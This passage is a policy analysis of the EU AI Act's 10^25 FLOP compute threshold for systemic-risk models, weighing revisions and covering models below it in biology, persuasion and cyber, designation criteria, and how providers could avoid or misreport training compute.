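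Much of the elevenfold difference comes from the two companies' methods, so it does not measure five months of algorithmic progress. Meta chose a dense design, while DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, which needs fewer operations for a model of the same size. Whatever the cause, the presumption does not apply to the more efficient company's model.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, is a more recent example. Moonshot reports 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion training tokens for the base model and about 15 trillion more for K2.5 itself. The same formula gives 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which also counts towards the legal total. To reach the threshold, reinforcement learning would have had to use about 70% as much compute as all the pre-training.

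Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. Its pre-training used about 1.8 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's did thirteen months earlier, and another increase of that size would take a model just past 10^25 FLOP. Efficient developers are also increasing their compute, so they may stay below the threshold only for a while.

### How many models are over the threshold

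When negotiators chose the threshold, the Commission thought it captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above it. Later totals conflict, even when they are attributed to the same source. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributes a count of 12 notable models to an Epoch AI report of April 2026, while its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* relays a figure of more than 30 for May. The lower figure can't be a full count if Epoch AI had already found more than 30 the year before. Even Epoch AI's count is probably too low for 2026, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for several leading closed models.

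Forecasts have been even less certain. Erben and colleagues extrapolated the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and the bounds of their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a narrower forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also predicts that each year will add more models than the year before. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

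### The case for 10^26

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, which does not represent the Commission's position, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against tying it to a fixed level of capability, because each improvement in efficiency would then lower the threshold, which would cover old models that had used the same compute less efficiently.

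The Act's wording fits this approach because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires changes to the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". There is a reason to lower a threshold with that aim when followers can match the current leaders with much less compute, as Kimi K2.5 nearly did. Algorithmic progress that leading developers share is not a reason by itself.

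The Act's purpose gives less support to a higher threshold. A model that can help someone break into computer networks can still cause harm after a better model appears. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts and builds defences. That is plausible for software flaws, which developers can sometimes fix within days, but less convincing for biological threats, because defences such as vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute.

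They also argue that a threshold is of little use if it identifies more models than the regulator can examine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. With more than 30 models over the threshold, that is about one person per model.

However, Article 55 makes providers test their own models, so the Commission does not have to evaluate each one thoroughly. It can read the reports and choose a few models for closer examination, provided it can check what providers report. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute and evaluation results.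 Hiring more evaluators would address the shortage without releasing any provider from its duties.

A more serious problem with 10^26 is that it might miss some of the models it is meant to select. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 would have been below the new threshold, although it was one of the most capable models in the world when it was released. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.3 × 10^25, would have been well below it. The Commission could still designate such models, or find on other evidence that they have high-impact capabilities, but it would have to act first.

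Erben and colleagues foresaw this kind of failure, warning that compute would no longer identify the leaders if developers stopped enlarging their base models and improved them through later training that used less compute. They saw no sign of this at the time, but their expert group worked only until June 2025. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, very likely with less training compute than its predecessor. One model does not establish a trend, but GPT-5 weakens the case for raising the threshold tenfold.

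A new fixed threshold would also become outdated. According to the study, the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so raising the threshold tenfold would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a threshold of 10^26 would capture at least as many models in 2028 as 10^25 did in mid-2025.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

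One way to avoid repeated amendments is to define the threshold relative to the largest known training run, so that it rises as runs grow. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule of this kind would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a fairly stable number within the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues have in mind.

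If the largest known run were Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5.0 × 10^25. The table compares this threshold with the present one and with 10^26 for seven models whose compute Epoch AI has estimated or whose developers have published the figures needed to calculate it.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above a tenth of Grok 4? | Above 10^26? |
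|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The relative threshold does somewhat better than 10^26 here because it excludes GPT-4 and keeps GPT-5. But this result depends on an uncertain estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If Grok 4 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would be above it. If Grok 4 used 7 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 would be below the threshold.

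This makes planning difficult. A competitor's training run could change the legal position of a company that had designed a model to stay below the threshold, or had budgeted for the duties above it. Erben and colleagues add that leading developers might time their disclosures to move the threshold. They suggest that following the general trend of leading runs would be more robust than following the single largest one. The Commission could also publish a figure at fixed intervals, based on the confidential notifications it receives, so that providers would not have to guess.

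A relative threshold would also fail to cover efficient models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 are below all three thresholds in the table, and a relative threshold would rise further above them as the largest training runs grow.

### The case for lowering or keeping it

People who believe the models of late 2023 were already dangerous have a reason to support reducing the threshold. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering every model as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model of that time. Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, so the duties would reach many smaller developers. Most of the added models would be no better than the leading models of 2023, which people have used for years without the large-scale harm that the systemic-risk rules are meant to prevent.

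A smaller reduction, to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cover DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5. It would also cover Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023 after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon 180B performs worse than the much smaller Llama 3 8B, so it would make little sense to presume that it matches the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues regard such older models as the main obstacle to a lower threshold and would lower it only as a last resort. They mention that a condition on the date of development could solve the problem, but think it would complicate the rules considerably.

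One reason to keep 10^25 is that providers already know the rule and have organised their compliance around it. Most of the companies above the threshold are large, and an unnecessary evaluation costs them relatively little. But as hardware improves and computation gets cheaper, the threshold gradually brings in developers for whom the duties are a heavier burden. Reaching 10^25 operations in a given time takes about a third as many H100 chips as older A100s. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists hardware efficiency, alongside algorithmic improvements, as a reason to adjust the threshold.

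Governments have mostly argued for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. That is a legitimate concern, but it has nothing to do with whether those firms' models are dangerous. Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision combined with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. Article 52(2) already lets providers do this, and making it easier would weaken the case for raising the threshold.

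The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators alongside the compute threshold under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act. According to recital 111, thresholds and tests may take into account how a provider will market the model and how many people it may affect. A threshold of 10^26 combined with a capability test would have a better chance of catching both GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 than either 10^25 or 10^26 alone. But unlike the compute estimate, the test can't be run until the model exists.

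### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would tell member states about its plans for an update on 18 September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from the broader simplification of EU digital law.

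The threshold had not changed by February 2026, when MLex obtained an internal note on the Commission's priorities for the year. LexisNexis' summary, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among them. The criteria for systemic risk were among the lower-priority items, although it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting those in 2026. That order is questionable if the review raises the threshold, because the Commission would then depend more on other criteria to identify capable models below it.

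In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The amending law of July 2026 did not change the threshold, and it was still 10^25 when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August.

No decision appears to have come since. The AI Board met again on 18 November 2026, and Uuk's summary of the meeting includes a review of technological developments but no proposal on the threshold. The Commission can now also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

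Any change will take time even after the Commission adopts it, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and either can extend that period by another three. At the growth rate that Erben and colleagues use, the compute behind the largest training runs roughly doubles in six months, so a threshold that fits the market when the Commission adopts it could already be too low when it takes effect. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing non-binding projections of its likely future level. Since a large training run typically takes two to six months, developers could then plan a model knowing roughly which threshold would apply when they finished it.

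## What happens to dangerous models below the threshold?

A small model built for one field can be more dangerous in that field than a general model that took a hundred times as much compute to train. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, in 2024. Under the AI Act, the provider of such a model may have none of the heavier duties. If a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission does not expect its provider to notify the Commission or meet the safety and security obligations, unless the Commission has designated the model.

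How much this matters depends on which dangerous models fall below the threshold. The best evidence comes from biology, political persuasion and cyberattacks.

### Protein and genome models

The American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, in June 2024. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 learned from data on billions of proteins much as a language model learns from text, by predicting parts that the developers had hidden. A user can supply part of a sequence or structure, or keywords for a function, and the model fills in the rest. EvolutionaryScale used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one.

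Evo 2 does something similar for DNA. The nonprofit Arc Institute released it with Nvidia and several universities in February 2025, and anyone can download it. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The model can predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and can write new sequences as long as a small genome.

Both have obvious medical uses, but the worry is that the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's functions with a seven-step model of a biological attack, from intention to the release of an agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They also cite earlier mathematical work suggesting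 that easing several steps raises the chance that an attack succeeds, even if every step remains.

The researchers based these judgements on ESM3's documentation and did no experiments to check them. They acknowledge that their seven-step model combines obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into one step, although these remain major obstacles. They also cite researchers who conclude the opposite, that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

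There is firmer evidence that such models can design working viruses. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, trained Evo models further on a family of viruses that infect bacteria, then used the models to write complete genomes. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, and the team started from a well-known natural template and needed an expert laboratory.

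As a precaution, EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin-related data from the training set of its downloadable model, and the Evo 2 team left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, trained a smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and restored some of the predictive ability that the filtering had removed.

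On this evidence, biological models are a plausible but not yet demonstrated hazard. That is a good reason to require testing, as Article 55 would if it applied.

### The American threshold for biological data

The United States briefly had a rule for such models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model's parameters, and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

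A lower threshold for biology makes sense because the usual relationship between compute and capability comes from language models, which are trained mostly on data unrelated to pathogens. A model trained only on proteins or DNA uses all its training compute on biology. The order identified such models by the amount of compute and the kind of data, both of which a developer knows before training begins.

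Even this line would have missed the model that most worries Qureshi and colleagues, the small version of ESM3 that anyone can run at home. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to it, but this is almost certainly the figure for the largest version. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, one pass through the data takes

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through the data to reach the published figure, while the 98-billion-parameter model would have needed fewer than three. EvolutionaryScale also gave a total of just over 10^24 FLOP for the 98-billion-parameter model when it announced the family.

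| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the US line for biological models? | Meets the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters (open) | about 6.5 × 10^21 per pass through the data | No | No | No |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No, it does not generate language |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters (open) | about 2.2 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No, it does not generate language |
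| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | about 7.2 × 10^23 | No | Does not apply | Yes |

EvolutionaryScale offers the 98-billion-parameter model only through an online service that filters requests. So within the ESM3 family, the American threshold would have covered only the version with tighter controls. It would also have covered Evo 2, which is larger and open.

### Making a small model persuasive

Llama 3.1 8B is in the table because of a study of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared participants' agreement with that position, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of people who had not had such a conversation.

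Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Adapting the message to the individual added less than a point. Post-training and instructions mattered more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively.

The most effective form of post-training used a reward model, a separate model trained on earlier conversations to recognize which replies changed people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the reward model picked one. This method added about 2.3 points across the small and large Llama models, and made Llama 3.1 8B roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of the time.

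At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 2.3 points matches the effect of about 29 times as much training compute. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and 29 times that is about 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. The comparison is rough because it combines two averages, each with a margin of error. But almost none of the compute behind the improvement would count toward the legal total. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a separate reward model, and drafting twelve replies in a live conversation is inference rather than training. The method can also leave the small model's parameters unchanged, so it would not create a new model under the one-third rule.

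The experiment probably overstates what such a system could do in an election, because its participants were paid and most voters will not spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax policy. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which is a separate concern. The experiment still matters for the threshold because it found that someone with a modest budget could match a leading model's persuasiveness using a model that the presumption does not cover.

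### Computer attacks and the open-weight delay

For cyber capabilities, the dangerous models that the threshold misses are general-purpose ones that catch up with the leaders. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four to seven months. If that gap held for Claude Mythos Preview, which brought a jump in cyber capability in April 2026, open-weight models would reach the same level between August and November.

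AISI's estimate compares open models with closed ones, and an open model can be on either side of the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is open and well above it. Ordinary efficiency progress is also too slow to bring most new capabilities below the threshold within seven months. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of about 1.9 in that time. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of about 2.8. Even at the faster rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would still take more than 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

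Some followers have used much less compute than this, however, as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 show. A model trained with as little compute could have strong attack skills, and its provider could publish the parameters without the evaluation that Article 55 requires above the threshold.

This makes the objection strongest for open models from efficient developers, who cannot withdraw the copies after someone discovers a danger.

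### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

Lawmakers foresaw that the compute threshold would miss some models. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a general-purpose model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, which the table applies to Kimi K2.5 and ESM3.

| Criterion | Kimi K2.5 | ESM3 |
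|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | About a trillion, 32 billion of them active for any token | 1.4 billion, 7 billion or 98 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | About 30 trillion tokens | 771 billion tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each type | Text and images in, text out | Protein sequences, structures and functions |
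| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including range of tasks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index; can use software tools | Strong on protein tasks; the usual general tests do not apply |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No reliable public figure | No reliable public figure |
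| (g) Number of registered end users | No reliable public figure | No reliable public figure |

The first three criteria add little information about a model below the threshold. Training compute is usually calculated from the number of parameters and tokens, so a model trained with little compute will generally have relatively few of both. The Commission would have to rely mainly on the other four criteria.

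Under criterion (e), the Commission could run Kimi K2.5 on the same tests as the leading models. If the results were close, it would have a strong case that the capabilities were equivalent. Its evaluators would not need the company's permission to test the model, because the parameters are public. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation, which matters for models that run AI agents.

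Under criterion (f), once a model has been made available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Commission may presume that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. This is not a second automatic threshold, because the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria, so the number of business users should not determine that decision alone.

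That restraint is sensible, because 10,000 businesses is a small number in the EU, which has more than 30 million. A middling model could reach it by being included in a popular office product. But the criterion works poorly for open models, which companies can copy and run without registering with the developer. Download counts are at best a rough substitute, since one company can download a model many times and pass it on to others.

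Article 51(1)(b) treats impact as an alternative to capability, so a mediocre model with enormous reach could seemingly be classified as posing systemic risk. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that such a model would not qualify. Its provider would have an arguable case against the classification before the Court of Justice.

### Who can start a designation, and whether anyone has

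The Commission can act on its own initiative or in response to a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must give its reasons. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision.

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong would therefore have to challenge it in court. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

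The compute threshold is convenient because providers whose models cross it have to come forward. To designate a model below it, the Commission has to find the model itself, gather the evidence and justify the decision. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and another through which companies that build on a model can report suspected violations by its provider. These channels are most useful once a model is in use, which is late to act on an openly released model.

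As of October 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have designated any model. Its factsheet *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the compute threshold is under review, and its page on enforcement since August 2026 describes technical talks with providers, but neither mentions a designation. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, although the article sets no date for it and allows for trade secrets. Providers of models above the threshold have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, so it should already know of models that belong on the list. Until it publishes the list, outsiders cannot tell which models it treats as posing systemic risk or check whether a capable model below the threshold is missing.

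### Counting users

Some harms depend less on what a model can do than on how many people use it. If a popular chatbot slants its answers on a political question, the effect can be large even if the model is far from the frontier. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy for the Joint Research Centre, proposes using reach to identify such models. It is one of six external studies that the centre published in October 2025 to inform how the EU applies the rules.

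According to *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, the study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Providers would report monthly figures for users of their own products and of their programming interfaces, which let other software use the model. The AI Office would add these up. Providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, while a model that reached millions of people could come under extra scrutiny.

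Most companies already count their users, so reporting would be a small burden, though a larger one might follow. CADE notes that the approach could bring more providers under the rules and that regulators would need expertise in problems such as bias and misinformation. It would also extend the systemic-risk rules beyond the most advanced models, which the researchers recognise is partly a political choice.

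Counting users would do little about the models discussed above. One person could use a downloaded model for a cyberattack, and the developer's monthly figures would not include people who run the model on their own computers. User counts are better suited to the risk of mass persuasion, but only if the persuasion comes through a widely used service. A campaign that adapts Llama 3.1 8B and runs it under another name would not show up in Meta's figures.

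Tests for particular dangers would catch more of the dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes combining general capability tests with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily a model produces harmful output. He points out that a model can score lower than the most advanced models on general tests and still help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A test that biologists had designed for the purpose would reveal that a model can provide dangerous biological information, which a general reasoning test might miss.

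Vanschoren describes such tests as quite mature for cybersecurity but still at an early stage for manipulation. To limit costs, he would reserve the most demanding tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields. That could recreate the original gap, because a small model that someone adapts for persuasion might meet neither condition. A quick, cheap screening test for every widely available model would avoid this, at least for the dangers it can detect.

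### Could the Commission designate ESM3?

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3. Annex XIII gives them one good argument, because criterion (d) names biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output and refers to the state of the art for each type. This suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models, among which it was a leader in 2024, rather than with language models such as GPT-5. The general capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed would be useless here, since ESM3 cannot answer the questions used to calculate it.

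However, Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, so it applies to ESM3 only if ESM3 is one. Designation cannot turn a specialised model into a general-purpose one. The definition in Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but it does not explain what either means.

ESM3 arguably qualifies as a general-purpose AI model. It can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that fits a given structure, and predict what a protein does. Other software can build on all of these abilities. The definition in Article 3(63) does not mention human language. Even ESM3's smallest version has more than the billion parameters that recital 98 treats as a sign of generality.

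The case against classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model is stronger. Its tasks all concern proteins, and the Commission already treats chess and weather models as too narrow. Recital 99 gives large generative models that produce text, audio, images or video as the typical example of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines treat language as central because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. ESM3 accepts only a fixed technical vocabulary of keywords for protein functions, so a user cannot ask it a question.

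The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII does not resolve this. Lawmakers may have been thinking of models like ESM3, as Qureshi and colleagues believe. But the mention fits equally well with a general model that can also process DNA, because the annex only sets out how to assess models that are already general-purpose.

The guidelines allow for the broader view, because the European Commission calls their test "not an absolute rule". But the provider could go to court, where the Commission would have to explain why a range of tasks within protein science is enough when its own guidelines exclude other specialised models. Covering the small open version would be even harder to justify, because its compute is probably also far below the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

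Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would also revise the guidelines, for example to recognise models that perform many tasks within one specialised field. The Commission could revise the guidelines on its own, but the change would need careful limits because a weather model also performs many tasks within one field.

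A more secure solution would be to amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. This would take new legislation and would need a clear limit, because it would extend the systemic-risk rules beyond the models lawmakers wrote them for. The paper also suggests adding biological models to the EU's list of dual-use exports, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Export controls could slow a model's spread to other countries but would not restrict its use within the EU.

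Even a valid designation would have a delayed and limited effect. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 before August 2025, so the company would seemingly have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties for general-purpose models. By then, people will have had three years to copy the small version. The duties could still matter for the larger versions, which the company controls, and for whatever it releases next.

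### What classification by use would catch

ESM3 does not come under the high-risk rules either. Protein design is not listed in Annex III, and a general research tool is not a safety component of a product in Annex I. Using ESM3 to design a toxin would be misuse rather than an intended purpose.

Research tools may fall outside the Act. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Because of the word "solely", a company that sells access to its model for commercial drug development would have difficulty relying on this exemption. A nonprofit that releases a genome model for scientists has a better claim. It may also fall outside the rules because placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity, although the supply can be free of charge. The rules could still apply to a company that later offers the same model as part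 of a paid service.

Most cyber tools also fall outside the high-risk list. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as software that helps keep an electricity network running safely. It does not cover AI that finds weaknesses in that network, whether for an attacker or for the owner.

Persuasion is the main exception, because some persuasive uses trigger obligations even when the model is below the compute threshold. Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to their output. A firm that sold a version of Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot for winning over voters would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation could also apply, even if Annex III doesn't list the use.

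A trigger based on intended use covers a dangerous model below the compute threshold only if someone declares the model's purpose or the authorities can prove it. A foreign group that ran a chatbot under false names would not register it in an EU database or carry out a conformity assessment.

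## How easily can each trigger be avoided, and does it apply in time?

Both triggers depend on what providers report about their own products. A model's provider calculates its training compute, and a system's provider decides what the system is for and whether an exemption applies. Some providers will make mistakes, and a few may lie. A trigger can also fail without being evaded if its duties begin only after the harm has happened.

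### Staying just below the compute threshold

All Article 55 duties apply to a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but none apply to one trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP unless the Commission designates it. Scores on GPQA Diamond have risen by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a provider that cut a planned run from 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP would lose about half a point. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would lose about 12 points by stopping at the threshold, and would probably accept the duties instead. The incentive to stop short therefore matters mostly to companies whose models would already be near the threshold.

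A provider can legally stop training below the compute threshold, and can now make up some of the lost performance with better post-training or with inference compute, which does not count toward the threshold.

Companies also have some freedom in what they count. Erben and colleagues warn that every accounting rule encourages developers to design models that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a company might publish its own synthetic data and then claim the exclusion for publicly accessible data. The claim ought to fail because the reason for that exclusion does not apply to data a company made itself, but the wording could permit it.

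Dividing the work between companies raises a similar problem. The Commission counts training that others carry out on the provider's behalf, so a provider could not avoid the threshold by hiring a contractor. But under the one-third rule, two independent companies that train a model in turn can sometimes take it past the threshold without either having to notify. It could be hard to tell whether they are independent if they share investors or a research agreement. Erben and colleagues would require a notification as soon as it is reasonably certain that the original and later training will together exceed the threshold.

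Failing to declare a model above the threshold, or understating its compute, breaks the law. The best-known AI companies would gain little from doing so, because everyone already assumes that their leading models are over the threshold. A less prominent developer has more to gain and attracts less attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States under its 2023 order and the United Kingdom all relied on figures from the developers, and that none set up an independent technical way to check them.

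### How the Commission could check

Erben and colleagues describe several checks, some of which the Commission could use now.

| Check | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Legal basis in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the hardware-based and model-based estimates, and energy use | A total that does not fit the chips, the model or the electricity bill | The provider supplies the figures | Yes: Articles 53 and 91, Annex XI |
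| Cloud companies' records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Misses company-owned data centres and runs split between cloud companies | Unclear; may need a new law |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who has access to enough chips | Customers can spread their use over several cloud companies | Unclear; may need a new law |
| A map of large computing clusters | Which companies could train a model above the threshold | Shows capacity, not what the owner did with it | None needed for public information; compulsory disclosure would probably need a new law |
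| Looking for models that perform too well for their reported compute | A figure that may be too low | Efficient training looks the same | Yes: the Commission can test models and demand explanations |
| Protecting whistleblowers | False or missing reports | Someone has to come forward | Yes: Article 87 and the EU's whistleblower directive |

Comparing estimates is the easiest of these checks, because most providers of general-purpose models must already document their training compute, training time and energy consumption. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates as evidence that a provider had broken the rules. They set the bar this high because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. But for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta would have needed to understate one estimate only about fourfold to bring it below the threshold, which is well short of a tenfold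 gap. The comparison is also better at finding careless mistakes than fraud, because a provider that was prepared to lie could adjust the chips, hours and tokens until both estimates agreed.

An open-source provider that claims to be below the threshold may have no records ready, because it is exempt from this documentation requirement. But anyone can count the parameters of a published model, so the main figure the provider could misstate is the amount of training data.

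Cloud records would give the Commission a source of information other than the provider. Cloud companies already collect the necessary data for billing, and Ansari rates this method as usable today. He also cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle because, according to Erben and colleagues, around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The EU would therefore need help from other governments or would have to encourage providers to submit cloud records voluntarily. The records are also less independent when the company training the model owns the cloud business, as Google does.

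President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, provided for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on large clusters. Its cluster rule started at a peak of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips. The EU would need a much lower limit, because a cluster a tenth of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

Test results are a weak guide to whether a provider reported its compute honestly. Kimi K2.5 performs so well for its estimated compute that comparing the two would raise suspicion even if Moonshot had reported every operation. The comparison could still justify asking Moonshot for an explanation. If a model performs as well as the leading ones, the Commission can designate it regardless of its compute, so a provider gains less by lying about compute.

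That leaves employees as the most likely source of evidence of fraud. The EU directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, but it would be hard to enforce against an American company that retaliates against staff in California.

Operation counts would be harder to falsify if meters on the chips themselves recorded them. Ansari reports estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. The threshold will probably have changed by then.

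### Avoiding the high-risk class by description

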